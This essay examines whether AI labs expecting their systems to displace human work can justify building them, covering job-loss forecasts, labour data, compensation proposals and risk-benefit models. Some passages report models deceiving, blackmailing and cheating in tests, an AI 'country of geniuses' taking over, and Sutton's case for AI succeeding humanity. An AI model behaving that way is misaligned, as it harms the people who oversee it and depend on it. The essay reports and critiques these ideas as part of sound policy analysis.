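# Whether AI labs that expect their systems to displace human work can justify continuing to build them

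## What do AI labs expect their systems to replace?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, review contracts and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot train rival models. Leaders of several of these companies have said publicly that their systems may take over a large part of the paid work people now do. Some have added that the technology could end human control of the future, or human life. The companies continue to build these systems, and people inside and outside the industry disagree about whether they can justify doing so.

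People in this dispute often conflate three expectations that need separate evidence. AI might take over many jobs while people move into others. It might take over nearly all work, leaving people no other jobs to move into. Or it might displace humanity itself, through extinction or through disempowerment, in which humanity suddenly or gradually loses the power to decide its own future. "Displacement of work" covers only the first two, in which AI takes over tasks or whole occupations that people used to be paid for.

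### Many jobs

The most quoted forecast comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In May 2025 he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, a range that runs to May 2030. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* describes the forecast as covering half of all white-collar jobs, not just entry-level ones. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that some people had missed the time range and took him to mean that AI was already destroying jobs, which he thought it probably was not.

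Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made similarly large claims without giving figures. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 he described some categories of job as "totally, totally gone", according to Fast Company's *Stop calling it inevitable*. He has also said that AI will "probably replace most of the jobs people do today", but *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen* (Schneid, 2026) notes that he expected the people affected to find new things to do. Mustafa Suleyman, as Microsoft's head of AI, gave the shortest deadline, telling the Financial Times in 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months.

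### Nearly all work

OpenAI's 2018 charter states its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition concerns what the systems can do rather than how many people remain employed. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), by OpenAI's economists, argues that an AI model may be able to do many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the occupation, because customers want a person, institutions need someone to hold accountable, or lower prices raise demand. OpenAI could therefore in principle reach AGI and leave most people employed, but employers would need one of these reasons in each occupation to keep people on for work that a machine does better. The company has also begun to talk about AGI less, and heise online's *OpenAI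 redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles from Altman that focus more on the present and on who holds power.

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, went further than the charter and explained how AI could displace workers. With earlier machines, he writes, a machine would take over 90% of a job, the worker would do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and output and wages would rise. When machines later took over nearly the whole job, as they did in farming, people moved to factories and then to offices. Amodei thinks AI could follow the same path but "would bet pretty strongly against it", for four reasons. First, AI is improving faster than people can adapt. Second, it covers so many mental abilities at once that a junior lawyer who loses out cannot count on finance or consulting instead, and it will probably be good at whatever new jobs appear.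 Third, it improves from mediocre to strong within each field, so it may displace the least able workers first, and retraining would do little for them. Fourth, developers look for each model's weaknesses and train the next one on them, which tends to close the gaps that usually leave work for people.

That is why he calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans". He favors remedies such as better data, redeployment of staff and higher taxes on the winners, but he expects them only to delay the problem: "In the end AI will be able to do everything." He thinks models technically able to do most or all jobs could arrive within one or two years, though perhaps much later. His forecast about entry-level jobs covers a longer period to allow for employers who are slow to adopt the models.

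Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Mechanize, Inc*, announced a start-up that would build simulated workplaces for AI models to practice in, with the aim of enabling "the full automation of the economy". They measured their market by total wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Mechanize makes training data and tests for AI models but is not itself a frontier lab. Its founders want the outcome that Amodei warns about, and they want it as soon as possible. They expect it to bring explosive growth and much higher living standards.

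OpenAI's leaders say they reject full automation. In *Built for broad benefit*, a plan published in June 2026, Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) wrote, "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want." They called that future unfulfilling and dangerous, and said people would still decide what is worth doing. It is unclear how many paid jobs that role would provide. The first of the plan's three goals is to build an automated AI researcher, and Altman and Pachocki think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, alongside its staff, by March 2028. Automating research is a step toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build more capable successors with less and less human work. In February 2026, Altman said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside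 them (Fortune, 2026). He included his own job among those that AI could do.

### Humanity itself

Lab leaders say that AI could cause human extinction or disempowerment, but they rarely say that they expect it to. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, published by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The one-sentence statement calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war.

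In his essay, Amodei asks the reader to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He writes that if this country chose to take over the world, it would have a fairly good chance of succeeding. He worries that a very capable system could behave in some strange way that turns out to be both persistent and destructive, because developers "grow" models more than they build them, and models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests. He calls this a real risk with a measurable probability, but doesn't give a number. He does not accept that the country would inevitably choose to take over, or that theory alone makes this probable, and he thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

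He also describes a slower route, through the loss of work. Ordinary people have political leverage partly because the economy needs them. If it stopped needing them, a few very rich people could end up controlling government policy. Unlike a takeover by machines, this would leave some humans in charge, but it would disempower most of humanity. Someone can therefore fear the loss of work without believing that any AI model will ever rebel.

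### Did the leaders soften their forecasts in 2026?

In May 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, said he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". He now thought a jobs apocalypse unlikely. The same week Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference at the Vatican that there was a real possibility of AI displacing human labor "at very large scale". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) contrasted the two views. Altman has mostly kept to his milder view. In July he predicted that people would be "much busier" after superintelligence than they had expected, which Tangermann (2026) reported somewhat critically in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to...*. By October he was saying that AI will upend jobs and that young people who start businesses can profit from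 it, according to Fore (2026) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*.

Amodei's case is less clear. He changed his emphasis for about a month, but probably not his forecast. On May 5, appearing with the head of JPMorgan Chase, he said that if AI does 90% of a job, people do the other 10% and that part grows to fill their time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, interpreted this as a change of position. But the January essay makes the same argument about a stage that ends once AI can do the last 10% too. Amodei also said in May that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause big disruption. By June he was suggesting that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

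Financial motives could explain both the earlier alarm and the softer remarks, so they do not settle what either man believes. The Decoder connected the softer remarks with the two companies' planned stock market listings. Stout (2026) had also attributed the earlier alarm to money, arguing in *The billion-dollar justification* that only the promise of a transformed economy could justify the sums investors had put in. Stout has an interest too, since he runs an AI company with a different product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, has no such product. He told Bloomberg that the big companies are betting on massive job replacement because "that's where the big money is going to be". Wilkins, in *The AI Industry Can’t Profit Unless It Replaces Human Jobs*, quotes him as doubting that the investments can pay off any other way.

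### The record so far

U.S. unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That is less than half the low end of the range Amodei warned of, about a year and a half into the five years he gave.

Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026 that companies blamed on AI, or roughly 5,000 a month. This count is a poor measure of displacement. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people quit. It may also include cuts with other causes, since blaming AI makes a company sound modern. A former Microsoft AI executive told Axios that AI was becoming the convenient explanation for any reduction in staff. Monthly counts also vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray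 & Christmas recorded 38,579 cuts that employers attributed to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. Goldman's own model, which estimates the net effect, showed a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June. Meanwhile, building data centers had raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, drew on the company's own research and found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often hand to Claude. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, noted that this fits badly with the warnings of Amodei, the chief executive. McCrory did find that hiring of young people had softened in the jobs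 most exposed to AI. Goldman has seen something similar among young tech workers. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, quotes the bank's view from August that the effects were clearly visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". Amodei's forecast was about young people starting office careers, so it could come partly true while the national unemployment rate stays low for some time.

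There is another reason not to rely too heavily on the 4.0% figure. Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist, estimated in October that AI could displace up to 9% of workers if it raises productivity by 15%, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. He also examined when earlier automation displaced workers, and found that the share of Americans in routine work, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew and fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reasonably infers that the layoffs may not come until a downturn. Still, displacing 9% of workers over perhaps ten years is far less than replacing nearly all work.

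Forecasters outside the labs put full automation much later than Amodei does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction) in April and May. It defined AGI as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

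The panel's dates differ from the labs' partly because its definition is stricter. "Every occupation", even with physical jobs excluded, covers far more than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work", and a great many people could lose their work before any system met the panel's definition. The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened and had passed three hours by the time it closed three weeks later.

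### What the builders owe

The forecasts range from a difficult decade for office workers to the end of human control, and the evidence so far best fits the mild end. Anyone who foresees a harm and helps to cause it owes the people affected a reason, so the labs' conduct is open to question even if their leaders are wrong about the dates. People can dispute whether losing work is a harm, but extinction plainly is one. In many disputes about dangerous products the maker can say that nobody knew of the danger, but the AI labs' leaders have warned of it publicly. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that AI's makers had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming".

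A lab that is honest about the job losses it expects has met one obligation, but it still has to justify building the systems. The Fast Company essay borrows an example from the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen, in which a kidnapper argues that children should be with their parents, and that the parents should therefore pay the ransom. Each step may be sound, but the argument is outrageous coming from the kidnapper because he made its premises true. A lab that warns of mass unemployment while selling technology that could cause it is in a less ugly position, since it hopes for great benefits and may not be able to prevent the unemployment by stopping.

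Labs most often justify continuing by saying that others would build the systems if they stopped. Three terms help in judging this reason. The replaceability argument is the claim that building a technology is permissible, or makes no difference, because someone else would build it anyway. The counterfactual difference of an act is the difference between the world with it and the world without it, including how other people react. Unilateral restraint is one lab's decision to stop or slow down without a promise that its rivals will do the same. The question is whether a company that expects its product to do grave harm may keep building it, either because others would or for any other reason.

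## Is the loss of human work a harm the labs must answer for?

Companies often put their rivals' employees out of work, and few people call it a wrong. John Stuart Mill gave the standard defense in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that whoever wins a competition for a job or a market benefits from someone else's disappointment, but the loser has no claim to protection unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. A lab could likewise argue that a model that reviews contracts better than a paralegal benefits clients, and that the paralegal was never promised a career.

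Mill defended competition because he thought it served the general interest. That is easier to believe when people who lose one job can find another. If AI could do nearly all work, as some lab leaders expect, a paralegal would lose the market for nearly every skill she has or could learn. What the labs owe her would then depend on how bad that loss is and whether anyone compensates her for it.

### What people would lose

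The loss of income tends to last. In 1993 the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan published a study of experienced Pennsylvania workers who had lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Years later these workers were still earning about 25% less than they otherwise would have, even though they had other jobs to go to.

Work also gives people a purpose and standing among their neighbors. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time than before, yet they borrowed about half as many library books, even though the library had made loans free. Jahoda later argued that a job structures the day, brings people into contact with others outside the family and gives them a recognized place in society. Lab leaders accept much of this. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*,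 a set of proposals from June 2026, includes the line "There is dignity in work." Amodei wrote in an essay of the same title that meaning, purpose and agency matter more in the end than money.

Marienthal is imperfect evidence of what a world without work would be like. The villagers were poor, and they were idle in a society that expected them to have jobs. Many retired people with decent pensions are content, and some of the shame of being unemployed might disappear if nobody worked.

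The loss of bargaining power is harder to dismiss. A worker can quit or strike, and an employer who needs her has to take that into account. Someone living on a monthly payment can't make such a threat, however generous the payment.

### The reply from history

People have predicted the end of work before, and so far they have been wrong. David Autor and his colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 held kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that labor's share of U.S. output has stayed around 60% for over a century, through the introduction of the assembly line and the computer.

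The gains from industrialization could take so long to reach workers that a handloom weaver might spend a whole working life without seeing them. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%.

A deeper problem is that this record depended on machines being unable to do the jobs people moved into, so it is weak evidence about AI that can do them. Drawing on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, Kulveit and colleagues argue that past machines either made people more efficient or took over narrow tasks, which left people free to move into more complex ones. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know which sum to do, whereas AI can increasingly do both.

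Economists have good reason to think people could still find work even if AI were better at everything, as long as computing power was scarce and had more valuable uses. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because her own time is worth more in the operating room. But the work might pay very little. If a dollar's worth of computing could do an hour of someone's job, no employer would pay that person much more than a dollar for the hour. In early 2025, shortly before co-founding Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, Matthew Barnett warned that AGI could push wages below what people need to live on.

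Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task. A few years of rising wages would therefore fit both the optimistic view and the pessimistic one.

### If states and firms no longer needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* is about what happens to people's influence once nobody needs their labor. Its argument has six steps:

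1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems cannot run without human labor and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
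5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich by automating can spend the money on lobbying against limits to automation.
6. If all of them drift the same way, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and at the extreme unable to feed themselves.

All this could happen while each AI model did exactly what its user asked.

The political part of the argument rests on the work of the sociologist Charles Tilly. States that needed taxpayers, skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to offer schooling and political rights in return. They also depended on police and troops, who could refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and automated its army would have even less need to listen.

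Human disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even get richer while they make fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a closely related argument in which it is clearer who is to blame. They worry more about the people who would be in charge than about Kulveit and colleagues' concern that no human may be. The name comes from the "resource curse", the idea that governments rich in oil neglect their people because they can do without them. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect everywhere, since states and companies would no longer need ordinary people. The Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence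 Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) summarizes the mechanism as AI becoming the dominant factor of production, which reduces the incentive to invest in people.

The oil comparison is weaker than either work's argument requires. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. In 2011, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined records going back to 1800 and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make countries more authoritarian. Defenders of the comparison can reply that Norway always needed Norwegians to staff its offices and its army, and that AI might remove this need too. That is true, but it makes the oil states weaker evidence about AI in either direction.

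Pensioners are a better counterexample. Rich democracies spend large sums on people who have stopped working, largely because those people vote and their votes count as much as workers' votes. Kulveit and colleagues expect voting to become less meaningful as officials rely on AI for advice and drafting, but they describe how this could happen without showing that it would. Still, the example is inconclusive, because pensioners live among voters who still work and who expect to draw pensions themselves.

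*Gradual Disempowerment* may also assume too much about the technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled, or if angry voters stopped it halfway, people would keep their jobs and the leverage that comes with them. And if AI systems reliably obeyed their owners, humans would remain in control, though perhaps very few of them. That would be a more familiar problem of inequality, but still a serious one for people who own no shares.

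Nobody has yet observed a state that does not need its people, so both arguments remain theories. Still, they give a reason to think that paying people for lost wages would not remedy all of the harm.

### The case for ending work

Mechanize's founders think the labs would benefit people by displacing human work. They argue that growth is slow because investment can build more machines but not more workers. In a standard model, output is A × K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is capital, L is labor and A is the level of technology. Doubling capital alone raises output by about a third, while doubling both capital and labor doubles it. If workers were software, an economy could spend its output on more of them, and some could do research that raises A. AIM Research's *This AI Startup Isn’t Helping Workers It’s Planning To Replace Them* describes this as letting labor, capital and innovation all keep pace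 with the economy.

Mechanize co-founder Tamay Besiroglu told TechCrunch when the company launched that besides wages, people have rents, dividends and government welfare to live on. Many people get little or no income from rents or dividends, so his answer leaves them only welfare. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, complained that Mechanize had no new policy ideas for the people it would displace. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'* quotes him calling the pitch "strangely devoid of empathy".

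Some philosophers welcome the end of work for reasons largely unrelated to growth. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher argues that paid work is bad for most people and getting worse. He says employers hold too much power over their staff, jobs are insecure, and work intrudes on the rest of life. By "work" he means only what people do for pay, so people could still garden and raise children. He thinks they could flourish in a life organized around games and other pursuits they chose for their own sake. But he worries that people would become passive if machines also solved the important problems.

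Nick Bostrom takes that worry further in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He calls the loss of jobs shallow redundancy, and thinks leisure can take the place of work. In deep redundancy, leisure activities have no practical point either, because a pill keeps you fit and a machine would teach your child better than you could. Bostrom still thinks such a life could be very good, with pleasure, beauty, and purposes that people set for themselves or one another.

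Both books argue persuasively that a life without a job need not be empty, but they mostly assume that somebody has already solved the problem of providing for everyone. A person can accept Danaher's whole argument and still object to losing her income in 2028.

A few people go further and accept that AI may replace humanity. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has argued this in talks and interviews since 2023. He reasons that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain power and resources over time. He therefore considers succession by AI inevitable, and suggests that people could be as proud of these systems as they are of their children.

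Even if AI systems will eventually inherit the world, it does not follow that anyone should help bring that about. Comparing them to our children does not justify it either, since parents do not usually expect their children to take over the neighbors' houses. A handful of researchers and companies would be choosing for billions of people who had not agreed, most of whom would presumably refuse. It is also unclear whether AI systems experience anything. If they don't, the world they inherited might contain nobody whose life went well.

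### Would compensation settle it?

If automation brings an economy's winners $10 trillion and costs its workers $6 trillion, the winners could repay the workers in full and still be $4 trillion ahead. Under a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939, this counts as an improvement whether or not the winners pay. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the test is redundant if they do pay and no consolation to the losers if they don't. Amodei writes that fast growth "should create the tax base for shared prosperity." That may well be true, but it only shows that the winners could pay.

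In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a contract in which an AI company promises, before it gets rich, to give away part of any enormous profits. In their example, the company owes nothing until its yearly profits pass 0.1% of world output, now a little over $100 billion, and gives away half of any profits above 10% of world output. The contract would bind a company that signed it, but no frontier lab is known to have done so. OpenAI adopted something comparable in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns and assigned the excess to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company's shares instead.

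Amodei's first proposal, in his May 2025 interview with Axios, was a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. (Tokens are the small chunks of text that models process.) His own company would have had to pay the tax. *UBI* (2025), a blogger's response to the interview, pointed out that the tax cuts then planned in Washington went in the opposite direction. A year later Amodei suggested funding a universal basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains, and gave no rate.

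Anthropic published more detailed proposals at the same time. At around 5% unemployment, the government would offer wage insurance and training grants and let publicly supported savings accounts hold stakes in AI companies. At 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance. Beyond that, Anthropic mentions basic income and public wealth funds but is less sure of the answer. The company says it is willing to help fund these measures but that voluntary action cannot replace a government response. So far it has committed $350 million, with $200 million for policy research and $150 million for early-career fellowships. Neither sum is compensation for people who lose their jobs. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reported the pledge in a week when Fortune put the company's value at $965 billion, about 2,750 times the amount pledged.

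OpenAI's proposals have moved toward public ownership. In June 2025, OpenAI (2025) suggested giving local communities a stake in the success of AI infrastructure. In April 2026, it released a longer paper proposing a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). The paper also backs higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder. OpenAI wrote only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together who would pay into the fund. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000. In July, Sam Altman was reportedly floating a more definite plan, in which leading AI companies would each give 5% of their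 equity to U.S. public funds (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026).

Futurism objected that such a fund would tie the public's welfare to the booms and busts of the tech industry. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want protection from regulation. A government that owned part of OpenAI would have a financial reason to regulate it lightly.

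Politicians have made larger demands. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax paid in stock. *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) cited estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, enough to pay each person about $1,000 a year at first. President Trump has also talked about the companies "giving back" to the public, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism for this existed.

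A House bill comes closest to what Amodei first suggested. It would tax major AI companies at 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever raises more, and the rates would rise with unemployment. The money would create jobs in fields such as construction and child care. For *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, Osmonbekov (2026) asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported AI taxes or public ownership, and neither responded. In September, Senator Mark Kelly proposed a federal trust fund for workers, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). Any of these proposals would bind the labs if enacted, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

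Even if these plans passed, the sums would be small beside the loss that the labs' leaders describe. The first payout from Sanders's fund, the most ambitious of the plans, would come to about $350 billion, or 2% of what American workers earn in a year. If AI companies earned as much revenue as the wages they replaced, a 3% tax on that revenue would recover only 3% of those wages. The fund could grow, and the House bill's rates would rise in a crisis, so these figures are only a starting point. Sums of this size would be reasonable if some office workers needed help during a difficult decade, but they would be far too small to replace most people's pay.

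American wealth funds would pay Americans, so most of the people who would lose out could not collect from them. Workers outside the United States earn roughly 70% of the world's wages. Of the schemes discussed here, only the windfall clause is meant to benefit humanity in general.

Money would also do little to restore lost bargaining power, and could reduce it further. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state became the main distributor of AI wealth, it would gain economic leverage over its citizens just as they lost theirs over the state. Ownership may help somewhat, since shareholders have rights that welfare recipients lack. Polcz and Bearer-Friend argue in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026) that a tax can secure the public's standing as a co-owner of AI. But a future legislature could cut the payments or sell the shares, and people whose labor nobody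 needed would have only their votes to stop it.

The labs can fairly say that they do not write tax law and that employers decide whom to lay off, but they could still sign a windfall clause now or endorse a particular bill at a particular rate. Anthropic says it is not working to make displacement more likely, which is hard to reconcile with training models that it thinks could become a general substitute for human labor. A company in that position owes the people affected more than a promise that there will be enough for everyone.

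## Could the benefits justify the risk, and who may decide to take it?

A lab could defend itself by arguing that AI will do so much good that somebody should build it, even if no other lab were trying to. Compensation for lost work would still matter, but only as a way to share the gains.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. He puts this case in personal terms, writing that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later and that he himself has survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

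The story about his father suggests a stronger claim, that people will die if AI is delayed. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI could prevent most of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to more deaths than the First World War did. Anyone who called for a pause would then have to justify it too.

Amodei does not go that far. His essay is mainly a plea to slow down, because he thinks an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. So even the head of a frontier lab accepts some delay in getting benefits this large. How long the delay should be, and how much risk is tolerable at the end of it, can partly be calculated, and an economist and a philosopher have each tried to do so.

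### What growth is worth to people who are already rich

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, set up the problem in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper that a journal published the following year. In his simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses T, the number of years to run the AI, so as to maximize

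e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, c₀ is consumption per person today, and u is the well-being a person gets from a given level of consumption. The first term is the chance that humanity survives, and the second is how well people live if it does.

The best choice is to stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals g/δ, the annual growth in consumption divided by the annual risk. For an average American that value is about 6, since economists put a year of life at around $250,000 and people consume around $40,000 a year. Another year with the AI adds 10% to consumption and brings a 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption, an expected loss of 6%, so continuing is worthwhile. But as people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption, and they should stop once the ratio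 reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula for well-being, u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where c is consumption, ū is a constant, and a higher γ means that extra consumption loses value faster. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich a person already is. In that case, Jones calculates that society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer if they survived a one-in-three chance of extinction.

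The answer changes when γ is 2. Well-being is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. The average American already has 6 of a possible 7 units, and no amount of wealth can add more than one. Society should therefore stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk were 2%, another year would bring an expected loss of 12% and a gain of only 10%, so society should not start, even if γ is 1.

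Jones says he made up these yearly risks, so he also built a version that doesn't need them. In it, AI poses a single risk at launch, and he calculates the highest risk worth taking. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
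| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle row, each future's score is its total well-being over time, with later years given less weight. The future without AI scores 325 and a future with fast growth scores 342, so launching is worthwhile if the chance of survival is above 325/342, or about 95%. Infinite consumption raises the score only to 350, because well-being cannot go above 7. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, raises the score to 458, because extra years of good life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does.

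For people in rich countries, growth justifies little risk unless γ is close to 1, and much of the economics literature uses higher values. The labs promise both wealth and cures, but in Jones's model nearly all the justification for taking the risk comes from the cures. Jones notes that poor people could reasonably accept more risk, since extra consumption is worth more to them. His calculation also assumes that the growth reaches everyone, which is doubtful if most people lose their wages.

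Jones's model left out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. Tom Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported a coding error in his results. With the error corrected, pausing was the best choice in some cases where he had previously found no reason to wait.

### The cost of waiting

The medical argument is central to Nick Bostrom's case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He says building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make, because everyone alive will die anyway if nothing changes. He considers only the interests of people who exist now.

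He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence succeeded, it would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone at once is x, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so for any x below 97%. If the resulting medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

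The 97% figure has attracted a lot of attention, but it compares launching immediately with never launching. Most people who want a pause want to launch later, when it is safer. For that choice Bostrom derives the best waiting time:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

In this formula, p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. Waiting a year lowers the risk by two percentage points, but 2.5% of people die in that year, and a successful launch would have saved four in five of them, or about 2% of the population. The gain and the loss nearly balance, so a long delay achieves little. The best wait is nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and zero if it starts at 5%.

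These waits are too short because Bostrom simplifies 40 remaining years of life into a 2.5% chance of dying every year, at every age. The 170,000 daily deaths he cites come to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people now alive will die decades from now. At that rate, far fewer people would die early in the wait, and the eight months in the example would become several years.

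In his more detailed versions, people who dislike gambling with their lives would wait longer, while the prospect of a better as well as longer life favors haste. He also expects safety work to go fastest just after a lab has built a superintelligent system, because researchers could then test the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly until one exists and then pausing before its full release, typically for months or a few years.

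People would disagree about when to launch even if they agreed on all the estimates. Someone who is 85 or gravely ill has little to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one. A healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for better odds. Bostrom thinks this strengthens the case for launching sooner, because he would give extra weight to people who are badly off, and many of them are old, sick or poor.

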